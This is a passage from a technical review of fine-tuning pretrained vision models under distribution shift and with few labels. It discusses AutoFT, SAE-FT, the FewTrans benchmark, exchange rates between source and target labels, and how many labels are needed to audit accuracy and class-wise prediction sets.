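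A toy experiment in the AutoFT paper, which fits the variances of ten independent coordinates, shows the uses and limits of proxy labels. A prior, which stands in for pretrained knowledge, sets every variance to 1. In the fourth coordinate, the source data have variance 0.001, but the proxy data have variance 1, as the prior predicts, so the search learns to ignore the source data there. In the fifth coordinate, the prior and the source data both give variance 1, while the proxy data have variance 0.001, which no weighting of prior and source can produce. Similarly, AutoFT can choose how much fine-tuning relies on pretraining over the source data, but it can't learn a rule that neither contains.

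Choi and colleagues claim that the search adds at most 5% to the compute of one fine-tuning run on most benchmarks, but their ImageNet settings seem hard to reconcile with this. They list 500 trials of 100 steps, which at their usual batch size of 512 is about 20 passes through the training data, twice the length of the WiSE-FT run described earlier. The trials may have used smaller batches.

### Gains on iWildCam and FMoW

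The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 without weight averaging. As before, the iWildCam score is macro F1.

| Method | Five shifted ImageNet sets | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 58.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 60.5 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 60.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| AutoFT | 61.5 | 38.3 | 42.3 |

The ImageNet gain comes almost entirely from ObjectNet, where AutoFT beat LP-FT by 5.3 points. On the other four sets its average was less than 0.2 points higher. The proxy set for ImageNet was also unusually cheap, because it came from ImageNet-C, whose makers corrupted ordinary photographs and kept their labels. (The paper gives its size as 1,000 images in one place and 15,000 in another.)

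Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned the larger ViT-L/14@336px with the loss weights they had found on ViT-B/16, and averaged the result with untuned CLIP. This model scored 52.0 on new cameras in iWildCam, 6.0 points above the previous best, FLYP. In FMoW's worst region it scored 51.8%, 1.5 points above the previous best, a model fine-tuned with a frozen patch-embedding layer. The FMoW gain is less certain because the error ranges of the two scores (0.4 and 1.1 points) just meet.

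Variations on the iWildCam experiment show where the gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from:

| Version of AutoFT (ViT-B/16) | New cameras |
|---|---|
| 1,000 proxy labels | 38.3 |
| 200 proxy labels | 37.2 |
| 10,000 proxy labels | 37.8 |
| Source validation labels instead of proxy labels | 35.8 |
| Loss learned on FMoW | 35.5 |
| Separate settings for each layer | 34.6 |
| Random search | 24.5 |

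Ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.0. Searching for fine-tuning settings with source labels raised this by only 0.8 points, and proxy labels from other cameras added another 2.5. Two hundred proxy labels gave two thirds of the full gain, and using more than 1,000 did not help further. Giving each layer its own settings made the result worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because the search could then overfit the proxy set.

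The comparison with FLYP and LP-FT is not quite even. Choi and colleagues chose the settings for those methods by source accuracy, so AutoFT had an extra 1,000 proxy labels. They don't report how well FLYP does when its learning rate is chosen with the same labels, or what happens when the proxy images are added to the training set.

The size of the proxy set must also be chosen. Choi and colleagues compared 100, 1,000 and 5,000 proxy images on iWildCam and chose 1,000 based on source accuracy. The comparison required 5,000 labelled images, although the final search used only 1,000 of them.

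### Labels from one shift, tests on another

AutoFT falls between robust fine-tuning and few-shot adaptation. It uses labels from outside the source distribution, which strict zero-shot robustness does not allow, but none from the distributions it is tested on. An ecologist could therefore label 1,000 pictures from existing camera sites once and use the resulting model at every later site, whereas few-shot adaptation needs labels from each new site.

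That works only if later shifts resemble the one in the proxy set. The loss learned on satellite images gained just half a point on camera traps, so the search does not find a generally robust loss. In a CIFAR-10 test whose final targets were two newer collections of similar photographs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 93.6%. AutoFT scored 95.1% with 100 source images for validation, 95.5% with 100 corrupted images, and 94.5% with images from a different collection, CINIC. Under a mild shift like this one, source labels can provide most of the gain, and labels from an unsuitable shift can be worse than source labels.

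*Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that validation scores on iWildCam correlate only weakly with test scores, which might make it hard to develop models for that dataset. AutoFT still made its largest gain there. Perhaps its 500 candidates differ so much in quality that even a rough validation score is enough to eliminate the bad ones.

A proxy set would help much less when the relation between inputs and labels changes. In the opening two-site example, labels from B would provide no information about a third site, C, unless C happened to behave like B.

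### Later results without a stated proxy set

Other methods have since closed most of AutoFT's lead with ViT-B/16. DiVE, which used no target labels, reached 37.2 on new cameras and 42.3% in FMoW's worst region. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.1 and 42.8% for its method, SAE-FT, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.5 points.

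SAE-FT first trains a *sparse autoencoder* on untuned CLIP's image embeddings, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of 16 features from a dictionary of 2,048. The features tend to match recognisable things, such as ladders or red paint. During fine-tuning, one penalty discourages the model from activating features that were inactive for the same image in untuned CLIP. The model can still strengthen "ladder" and weaken "red paint" to tell a fire engine from a pickup truck. Another penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't express.

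Morelli and colleagues chose the strength of these penalties by a search, but they don't say which labels they used to score it, so their results don't show whether a developer can now match AutoFT without labels from outside the source. A much simpler penalty on the squared change in the embedding also scored 42.8% on FMoW, but only 34.7 on iWildCam.

Results for larger models are harder to compare. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tests ViT-L/14 on both datasets but reports ordinary accuracy, which gives less weight to rare animals than macro F1 does and can hide poor performance in a single region.

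### AutoFT with 4 to 32 labels per class

Choi and colleagues also tried AutoFT with little training data, on detecting tumours in PatchCamelyon's tissue images and on judging whether a sentence shown as a picture is positive or negative (Rendered SST2). In both tasks, the training, validation and test images come from the same distribution, so the results measure performance with few labels, not under distribution shift.

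| Task and method | 4 per class | 16 per class | 32 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, FLYP | 66.9 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| Tumours, AutoFT | 68.1 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Sentences, FLYP | 61.3 | 65.6 | 68.0 |
| Sentences, AutoFT | 65.0 | 67.5 | 69.0 |

The column headings give only the number of training labels. AutoFT uses an equal number of validation labels for its search, so "4 per class" means it uses 8 per class, or 16 in total. With 16 training and 16 validation labels per class, AutoFT scored 76.8% on tumours and 67.5% on sentences. FLYP scored 76.4% and 68.0% when it trained on 32 labels per class. The two methods therefore perform about equally with 32 labels per class, though FLYP may have used additional labels for validation.

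With 32 ImageNet images per class, AutoFT beat FLYP by 2.2 points on the shifted ImageNet sets. Its validation images also came from ImageNet, so in this case searching with source labels alone improved robustness.

### What "four labels" can leave out

Source accuracy is often a poor guide to robustness, as the choice of learning rate in the WiSE-FT experiments showed. When Morelli and colleagues doubled the number of active features in SAE-FT from 16 to 32 without retuning the penalties, ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.3 points and ImageNet-R accuracy by 6.5. Selecting by source accuracy would still have picked the right setting, but a small validation set could easily miss a 0.3-point difference. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* also found that minor changes to the training settings made a relatively large difference, mainly on FMoW.

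Many few-shot studies use target labels to choose fine-tuning settings but don't include them in the count of labels used. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the "validation set illusion" in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. Some earlier studies tuned on a large validation set from the same dataset as the few training images. Others used default settings that someone had already worked out for that dataset, so they relied on the extra labels indirectly. Someone with only four labelled images can't use either approach.

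Luo and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by fine-tuning DINOv2-small, an image network pretrained without labels, on ten tasks drawn from EuroSAT satellite images, with one labelled image per class. Across tasks, the best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate varied 25-fold for the main network and 20-fold for the head. Some of this variation could be noise, because several settings may do almost equally well. But within a single task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings.

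Cross-validation on the few training labels is the obvious substitute for a validation set, and it worked better for MixPro than one might expect. It is impossible with one image per class because no image is left to test on. With slightly more images, Luo and colleagues found that it still did worse than settings tuned for average performance across the whole dataset. Cross-validation may have worked better for MixPro because MixPro trains only a linear classifier and has thousands of source examples to stabilize training.

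### FewTrans and the luck of the draw

Luo and colleagues' benchmark, *FewTrans*, has ten datasets, including textures, flowers, fungi, sketches, aircraft and plant diseases. For most datasets, each task uses between 2 and 15 randomly chosen classes, with at most ten training images per class, and the number of images varies by class. A method's score is its average over 600 tasks per dataset. The training and test images in a task come from the same distribution, and there is no source dataset, so FewTrans tests adaptation to a few labels but not recovery from a shift, which Luo and colleagues name as future work.

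FewTrans uses 600 tasks because the choice of training images has a large effect on accuracy. With one labelled image per class on EuroSAT, DINOv2-small's accuracy can range from below 50% to above 80%. If 95% of draws fall within that range, the standard deviation is about 8 points. An average over three draws, a common number in earlier papers, would then have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With 600 draws, the margin shrinks to about 0.6. FewTrans also tests methods on the same draws, which makes comparisons between them more precise.

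### Averaging over settings instead of choosing one

FewTrans avoids the need for a target validation set by not choosing. A method adapts the pretrained network separately with each of $N$ settings, which gives $N$ classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_N$, and the prediction is the class with the highest average score:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x).$$

Luo and colleagues tried this with DINOv2-small on one-label tasks, using nine combinations of learning rates.

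| Dataset | Worst setting | Average of the nine | Best setting | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.4 |

Picking one of the nine EuroSAT settings at random would give 60.0% on average. The ensemble came within a percentage point of the best setting without anyone having to identify that setting, and on aircraft it beat all nine. A plausible reason is that classifiers trained with bad settings make scattered mistakes that partly cancel, while those trained with good settings tend to make the same predictions.

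The grid of settings still has to include some good ones. Luo and colleagues found its centre by tuning on a separate dataset, then tried learning rates five times higher and lower. This tuning uses labels, but none from the target, and it is done only once for all targets. The results changed little when they used a factor of three or ten instead of five.

They also argue that the ensemble is fair because it penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings. The evidence is modest, because the correlation between a method's sensitivity and the gap between its best setting and its ensemble was 0.38, so sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the gap.

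The ensemble also takes more compute at prediction time, since every image goes through $N$ networks. The weight averaging in *Model soups* produces a single network, so each image goes through only one. This averaged network often beat the best individual model on ImageNet and its shifted versions. But the individual models were trained on plentiful data, and weight averaging might work less well after training on a few images.

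### The case for fine-tuning every layer

Luo and colleagues conclude that the choice of pretrained model matters far more than the choice of adaptation method. With full fine-tuning, six ordinary-sized networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes averaged between 68.9% and 78.0%. All but the oldest, ResNet-50, were within 0.6 points of each other. DINOv2-base, pretrained on 142 million images, averaged 85.3%. Eight ways of adapting CLIP's image network, leaving out the linear probe, were within 1.3 points of each other.

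Simple full fine-tuning did well compared with methods designed for CLIP. The last column of the table shows accuracy on classes with no training images, which CLIP can still recognise by name.

| How CLIP adapts | Training classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| CoOp | 80.1 | 66.8 |
| MaPLe | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| CoCoOp | 81.5 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning both networks | 82.7 | 71.3 |
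| Fine-tuning the text network | 83.8 | 71.2 |

Luo and colleagues found that all three prompt-learning methods did worse than untuned CLIP on new classes, while full fine-tuning did better. This casts doubt on methods that build on MaPLe, such as PromptMargin, although the study did not test PromptMargin itself.

They also describe full fine-tuning as consistently better than methods that train few parameters, but their figures don't support this. When they adapted only CLIP's image network, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0%, LoRA 81.2%, and a method that adds small modules between layers 82.3%. In a direct comparison over 6,000 tasks, LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.85 points, though the difference was not statistically significant on six of the ten datasets. These results suggest that full fine-tuning is a strong baseline and that more elaborate methods gain little over it.

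Surprisingly, training every weight on a few images does not lead to severe overfitting. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates, which moved the weights in each block by a total distance of only 0.01 to 0.07. But LoRA moved them by 0.4 to 1.0 and did slightly better, so small movement can't be the whole explanation.

These results do not contradict the surgical fine-tuning experiments, where tuning all layers on a few satellite images sometimes made CLIP much worse. That network had already learned the task from plentiful source data, and tuning could damage what it had learned. FewTrans starts from a general pretrained network that has not yet learned the task.

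### Reporting a fair label count

A single number of "shots" hides too much. A study should report the target labels used for training and those used for choosing settings separately, and say where each came from:

| Experiment | Target labels for training | Labels for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|
| AutoFT on new cameras | 0 | 1,000 from other cameras |
| AutoFT on tumours, "4 per class" | 8 | 8 from the target |
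| Surgical fine-tuning on Camelyon17 | 100 | 100 from the target |
| Census embeddings | 32 | 32 from the target |
| MixPro with cross-validation, two classes | 4 | the same 4 |
| FewTrans | at most 10 per class | none from the target, some from another dataset |

"Settings" should cover everything chosen using labels, including when to stop, which layers to train and how large the validation set should be. It also helps to know how many settings were compared, because 100 labels that are enough to choose between two settings may be useless for ranking 500. If annotators searched through unlabelled images to find a balanced set, the report should include how many they looked at. If labels are clustered, as with patches from one slide, it should also include the number of slides or patients.

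Competing methods should get the same number of labeled examples and be free to use them for validation or training. Zeng and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested using all 64 labels for validation against splitting them evenly between validation and training. The same test for AutoFT would give FLYP the 1,000 proxy images, in one run to tune its settings and in another as extra training data.

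## How many target labels theory requires and an audit needs

A fair count of the labels a method used does not tell a developer how many to collect for a new target. Learning theory gives a rough estimate of how many source labels it takes to match one target label in training. Sampling error gives a firmer estimate of how many labels are needed to check the trained model, and that number is often larger than the number needed for training.

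### An exchange rate between source and target labels

The bound for Project and Probe counts only target labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, derive a rate that includes both. A developer picks a classifier $h$ from a fixed class. Its *excess error* is how much more often it errs than the best classifier in that class, $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ on the source and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ on the target. The source has *transfer exponent* $\rho$ if, for some constant $C$,

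$$C\,\mathcal{E}_S(h) \ge \mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho} \quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the class.}$$

With $C = 1$, a classifier with 1% excess error on the source has at most 1% on the target if $\rho = 1$, but may have as much as 10% if $\rho = 2$ and 32% if $\rho = 4$.

A source with few inputs near the decision boundary has a high exponent $\rho$. Suppose inputs lie on a line, the correct label changes at 0, and a classifier places the change at $t$, between 0 and 1. If target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classifier mislabels a fraction $t$ of them. If source inputs thin out towards the boundary, with density $2x$ at $x$, it mislabels only a fraction $t^2$ of them, so $\rho = 2$. The nearest of 10,000 source points typically lies about 0.01 from the boundary, as does the nearest of 100 target points, so the two samples locate the boundary about equally well.

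In general, with $N$ source and $M$ target labels, the best excess target error that any method can guarantee is of the order

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{N}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\; \left(\frac{d}{M}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the class is. Both $\beta_S$ and $\beta_T$ lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when labels are less noisy. If the noise is equal and we ignore $d$, $N$ source labels are worth about $N^{1/\rho}$ target labels. Ten thousand source labels are worth 10,000 target labels at $\rho = 1$, 100 at $\rho = 2$ and 10 at $\rho = 4$.

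At $\rho = 2$, each of those 100 target labels replaces 100 source labels on average. The next one replaces about 200, because matching 101 target labels takes $101^2 = 10{,}201$ source labels. Source labels are worth more than target labels when $\rho$ is below 1. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) uses the same count, $N^{1/\rho}$, and points out that this happens when the source has more cases near the decision boundary.

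The exchange rate also affects which labels to buy. In the example on the line, reaching an excess error of 5% takes about 20 target labels or 400 source labels, so target labels are the better purchase unless each costs more than 20 times as much as a source label. For an excess error of 1%, the break-even price ratio is 100. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that spends equal amounts on both kinds of label, doubles the budget each round, and stops when either set is good enough. It needs unlabelled target inputs but no estimate of $\rho$, and its total cost is close to that of the cheaper option.

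### Why the rate gives only orders of magnitude

The exchange rate requires one classifier to be best on both source and target. No classifier is best at both of the sites with identical inputs and opposite answers, so $\rho$ is infinite and labels from site A are of no use at site B.

The formula also omits constants and describes the worst source-target pair with a given exponent. The studies of hospitals, cameras and census data don't report $\rho$, and a developer can't look it up.

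A two-class linear probe on 1,024 embedding entries has $d = 1{,}025$. With $\rho = 2$ and equal noise, $N$ source labels are equivalent to $\sqrt{dN}$ target labels, so 10,000 source labels are equivalent to about 3,200 target labels, rather than the 100 obtained by ignoring $d$. With 32 target labels, the target half of the formula is as uninformative as the Project and Probe bound was for the full embedding.

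### When source and target labels work better together

Because the formula takes the smaller of two terms, a developer who knew which dataset was more informative could ignore the other and still get the best rate. That seems to contradict the success of methods like MixPro, which combine both datasets.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, show that this holds only for some problems, and spurious correlations are an important exception. Suppose the bird and the background each predict the label perfectly in 10,000 source pictures, but the background is right only half the time in the target. A learner with only source data can't tell a bird-based classifier from a background-based one, so its target error could be 50%. With only ten target labels, the error would be roughly 10%, even for a simple threshold without label noise. But a background-based classifier has only a 1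 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten target labels right, so they almost always rule it out. The source pictures then determine the bird-based threshold to within about 0.01%, provided the birds look the same in source and target.

When both the loss and the class of predictors are convex, as in linear regression, combining the datasets cannot improve the rate. It can still improve the constant, so this result is compatible with the moderate gains in MixPro's squared-error analysis. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) finds further cases with more flexible predictors in which using both datasets beats using the better one alone.

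### Measuring accuracy with a few dozen labels

Whatever the developer trains on, someone has to find out whether the model works on the target. If its true accuracy is $p$, a test on $M$ independent labelled cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$. At 80% accuracy this gives:

| Test labels | Standard error, points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1 | 66% to 94% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 72% to 88% |
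| 246 | 2.6 | 75% to 85% |
| 1,537 | 1.0 | 78% to 82% |

With 32 labels, the 95% confidence interval around a measured accuracy of 80% extends about 14 points either side. A developer whose model scored 90% on the source and 80% on 32 target cases can't tell whether its accuracy is lower on the target.

A collapse in accuracy is much easier to detect. Suppose the developer expects 90% accuracy and raises the alarm if the model gets six or fewer of ten cases right. A model that is 90% accurate triggers the alarm about 1% of the time, and one whose accuracy has fallen to 50% triggers it 83% of the time. But if accuracy has fallen only to 80%, the model triggers the alarm just 12% of the time.

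Comparing two models on the same cases takes fewer labels than testing each on a separate set, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Suppose adaptation raises accuracy from 80% to 84% by fixing 8% of cases and breaking another 4%. Detecting this improvement with 80% probability takes about 580 test labels, compared with about 1,440 per model if each has its own test set. The four-point gain in this example is roughly MixPro's average lead with two labels per class.

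An audit needs labeled target examples that are independent of one another, unlike patches from the same slide. The examples also have to be fresh, because a model tends to do better on examples used to train it or choose its settings.

### Classes that fail behind a good average

An overall figure can hide a failing class, as average accuracy hid the failures on Waterbirds. This can also happen with *prediction sets*, which give several possible labels when the model is uncertain. To build one, a developer computes a score for each class, such as one minus its predicted probability, and includes every class whose score is at or below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases whose set contains the correct label. For 90% coverage, the developer computes the correct label's score for each of some labelled cases and sets the threshold at about the 90th percentile of those scores.

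With ten equally common classes, a method can reach 90% coverage overall while covering nine classes 100% of the time and the tenth never. *Class-wise coverage* requires 90% for every class separately, so each class gets its own threshold. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) set thresholds using source labels and tested them on shifted data. The table shows coverage in percent, then the average number of labels per prediction set.

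| Shift | Overall, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Set size, one threshold | Set size, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 actions, new people | 88.1 | 69.9 | 77.2 | 3.85 | 4.74 |
| 5 actions, new dataset and sensor | 50.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 100 kinds of photograph, added noise | 83.8 | 38.7 | 66.9 | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| 65 kinds of object, clip art to photographs | 98.1 | 19.2 | 86.4 | 1.56 | 3.31 |
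| 345 kinds of object, sketches to photographs | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 4.88 | 13.93 |

When the model moves from clip art to photographs, its overall coverage is 98.1%, but it misses four in five cases for one kind of object. Separate source thresholds largely fix this. They don't help with the new sensor, and for sketches they improve coverage for the worst class but lower average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. Source labels alone aren't enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

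### Why unlabelled target inputs are not enough

Han and colleagues prove that no method can solve this problem in general using only unlabelled target inputs. For example, a tenth of the pictures from a new camera might clearly show ocelots, while another tenth show a blurred cat to which the model assigns a low probability of being an ocelot. The blurred cats could all be ocelots or all be domestic cats. The pictures are the same in both cases, so a method without target labels cannot distinguish them.

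If the blurred cats are ocelots, they make up half of all ocelots. Covering 90% of ocelots then requires including "ocelot" for at least 80% of the blurred pictures, even if every clear picture is covered. If the blurred cats are domestic cats, including "ocelot" for those pictures is unnecessary and adds at least 0.08 labels to the average set.

The proof allows the relation between inputs and labels to change in any way. If only the class frequencies change, separate thresholds for each class, set on source data, still work. Han and colleagues simulated this case, and average coverage of the worst class stayed between 88.7% and 89.2%.

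### Labels for an audit of every class

Their audit takes labelled target cases from each of $K$ classes and sorts the scores of the correct labels within each class. The highest score is the largest finite threshold it can choose. With $m$ cases, there is a $0.9^m$ chance that even this score is too low for 90% coverage. To be 95% confident about all classes at once, the audit allows each class a failure probability of $0.05/(2K)$ on this side, so it needs

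$$m \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/2K)}{\ln 0.9}.$$

For ten classes, this gives 57 labels per class, or 570 in total. If a class has fewer than 57 labels, the audit includes it in every prediction set, which guarantees coverage but gives the user no information.

Accurate thresholds take many more labels. Han and colleagues prove that placing all $K$ thresholds within $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values takes a number of labels of the order

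$$\frac{K\log K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The expression includes $K$ because each class needs its own labels, and $\log K$ because all the thresholds must be accurate simultaneously. It equals about 2,300 for $K = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to the score, so a threshold of 0.65 would be acceptable if the ideal one were 0.6. A tolerance of 0.1 on coverage would make little sense here, since a set that always lists every label has 100% coverage, only ten points above 90%.

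The figure of 2,300 leaves out constants and the desired confidence. In simulations, a 90% chance of success required between 0.84 and 2.2 times $\ln(K/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ labels per class, where $1 - \delta$ is the confidence level. For ten classes and 95% confidence, that would be roughly 4,400 to 11,800 labels in total. The simulated scores were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so real scores could require more or fewer labels.

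These counts assume that the developer can ask for a given number of cases from each class. When cases arrive at random, the rare classes determine how many must be labeled, as with the camera traps, where finding 57 ocelots would take about 1,900 pictures. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. The audit needed 91 labels per class, but after $345 \times 91$ random draws, 59% of classes on average still had too few.

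On the 60 actions with new people, thresholds set from 19 target labels per class were worse than source thresholds. They gave larger sets and lower average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes (75.7%, against 79.3%). Target thresholds matched source thresholds at about 42 labels per class, or 2,500 in total. Even thresholds from the full pool of target labels reached only 83.6% coverage in the weakest tenth, partly because the lowest six of 60 noisy estimates tend to fall below their true values. At 79 labels per class, the audit's sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds, which lack the audit's joint guarantee. At 149 per class, they were still 2.25 times as large.

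### Audited conformal prediction

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) look for inputs on which the old model is unreliable instead of auditing every class. They use half of the labelled target cases to train an *audit model*, which uses signals such as the old model's confidence and the input's distance from the source data to predict whether the old model's answer is right. They use the other half to set the thresholds, either after correcting the old model's probabilities or by requiring 90% coverage in each of several groups that the audit model defines.

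In a two-class problem, the audit can correct a prediction as well as flag it. If the old model predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives that prediction a 20% chance of being right, the probability of "no tumour" is 80%, so the corrected prediction is "no tumour".

Zhou and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with five classes, where the labels of a tenth of the target cases had become hard to predict. The table compares coverage on those hard cases for standard thresholds, a network retrained on target labels, and the audit with groups. All three had overall coverage close to 90%.

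| Target labels | Standard | Retrained network | Audit with groups | Audit's set size on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45.1 | 81.1 | 74.1 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 44.9 | 70.0 | 84.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 44.8 | 67.6 | 90.2 | 4.3 |
| 2,000 | 46.5 | 69.7 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

More labels don't help the standard method, because it only adjusts the average. With 1,000 labels, the audit reaches 90% by listing more than four of the five classes for a typical hard case. A set that large mainly serves as a warning not to rely on the model. With 200 labels, the retrained network covers more hard cases, but it lists about 3.8 classes for easy cases too. It is also a weak baseline, because it trained from scratch on half of the labels instead of adapting the old network.

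The hard cases were probably easier than Zhou and colleagues describe. If the labels for these cases were completely random, standard sets averaging 1.4 of five classes would cover 29% of them, not 45%.

In the Camelyon17 experiment, 90% of the images came from the source hospital and 10% from another. With 200 to 2,000 target labels, the audit again improved coverage on unreliable cases while keeping prediction sets small on average. Identifying the unreliable cases for this evaluation required another 5,000 labelled target images.

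The coverage guarantee for hard cases depends on how well the audit model identifies them. If they make up a tenth of the target distribution and the audit model puts 3% of all cases in the wrong group, the guaranteed coverage of hard cases falls from 90% to 57%. Zhou and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation, and it is worse when there are few labels, because the labels must be split in half.

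### Certifying a repair can take more labels than making it

At site B, ten labels were usually enough to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. Ten fresh labels would measure the new accuracy only to within about 25 points. Measuring it to within five points takes 246 labels.

On Camelyon17, retraining the first layer on 100 patches gave 95.6% accuracy. Confirming that accuracy to within one percentage point would take about 1,600 independent patches. MixPro can adapt a ten-class model with 20 labels, but a class-wise audit of the result needs 570 labels to give every class a finite threshold.

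Adapting the model takes fewer target labels than auditing it because the source data have already narrowed the choice to a few plausible classifiers. Using the source data in the same way to save labels in an audit would require assuming that source and target are related as the developer hopes, which is the assumption the audit is meant to test.

The difference disappears when adaptation improves accuracy by a large amount. On CIFAR-Flip, retraining the last layer raised accuracy from zero to 93.8%. Ten fresh labels would be enough to show that the retraining had worked, but not to tell whether the network was 94% or 85% accurate.
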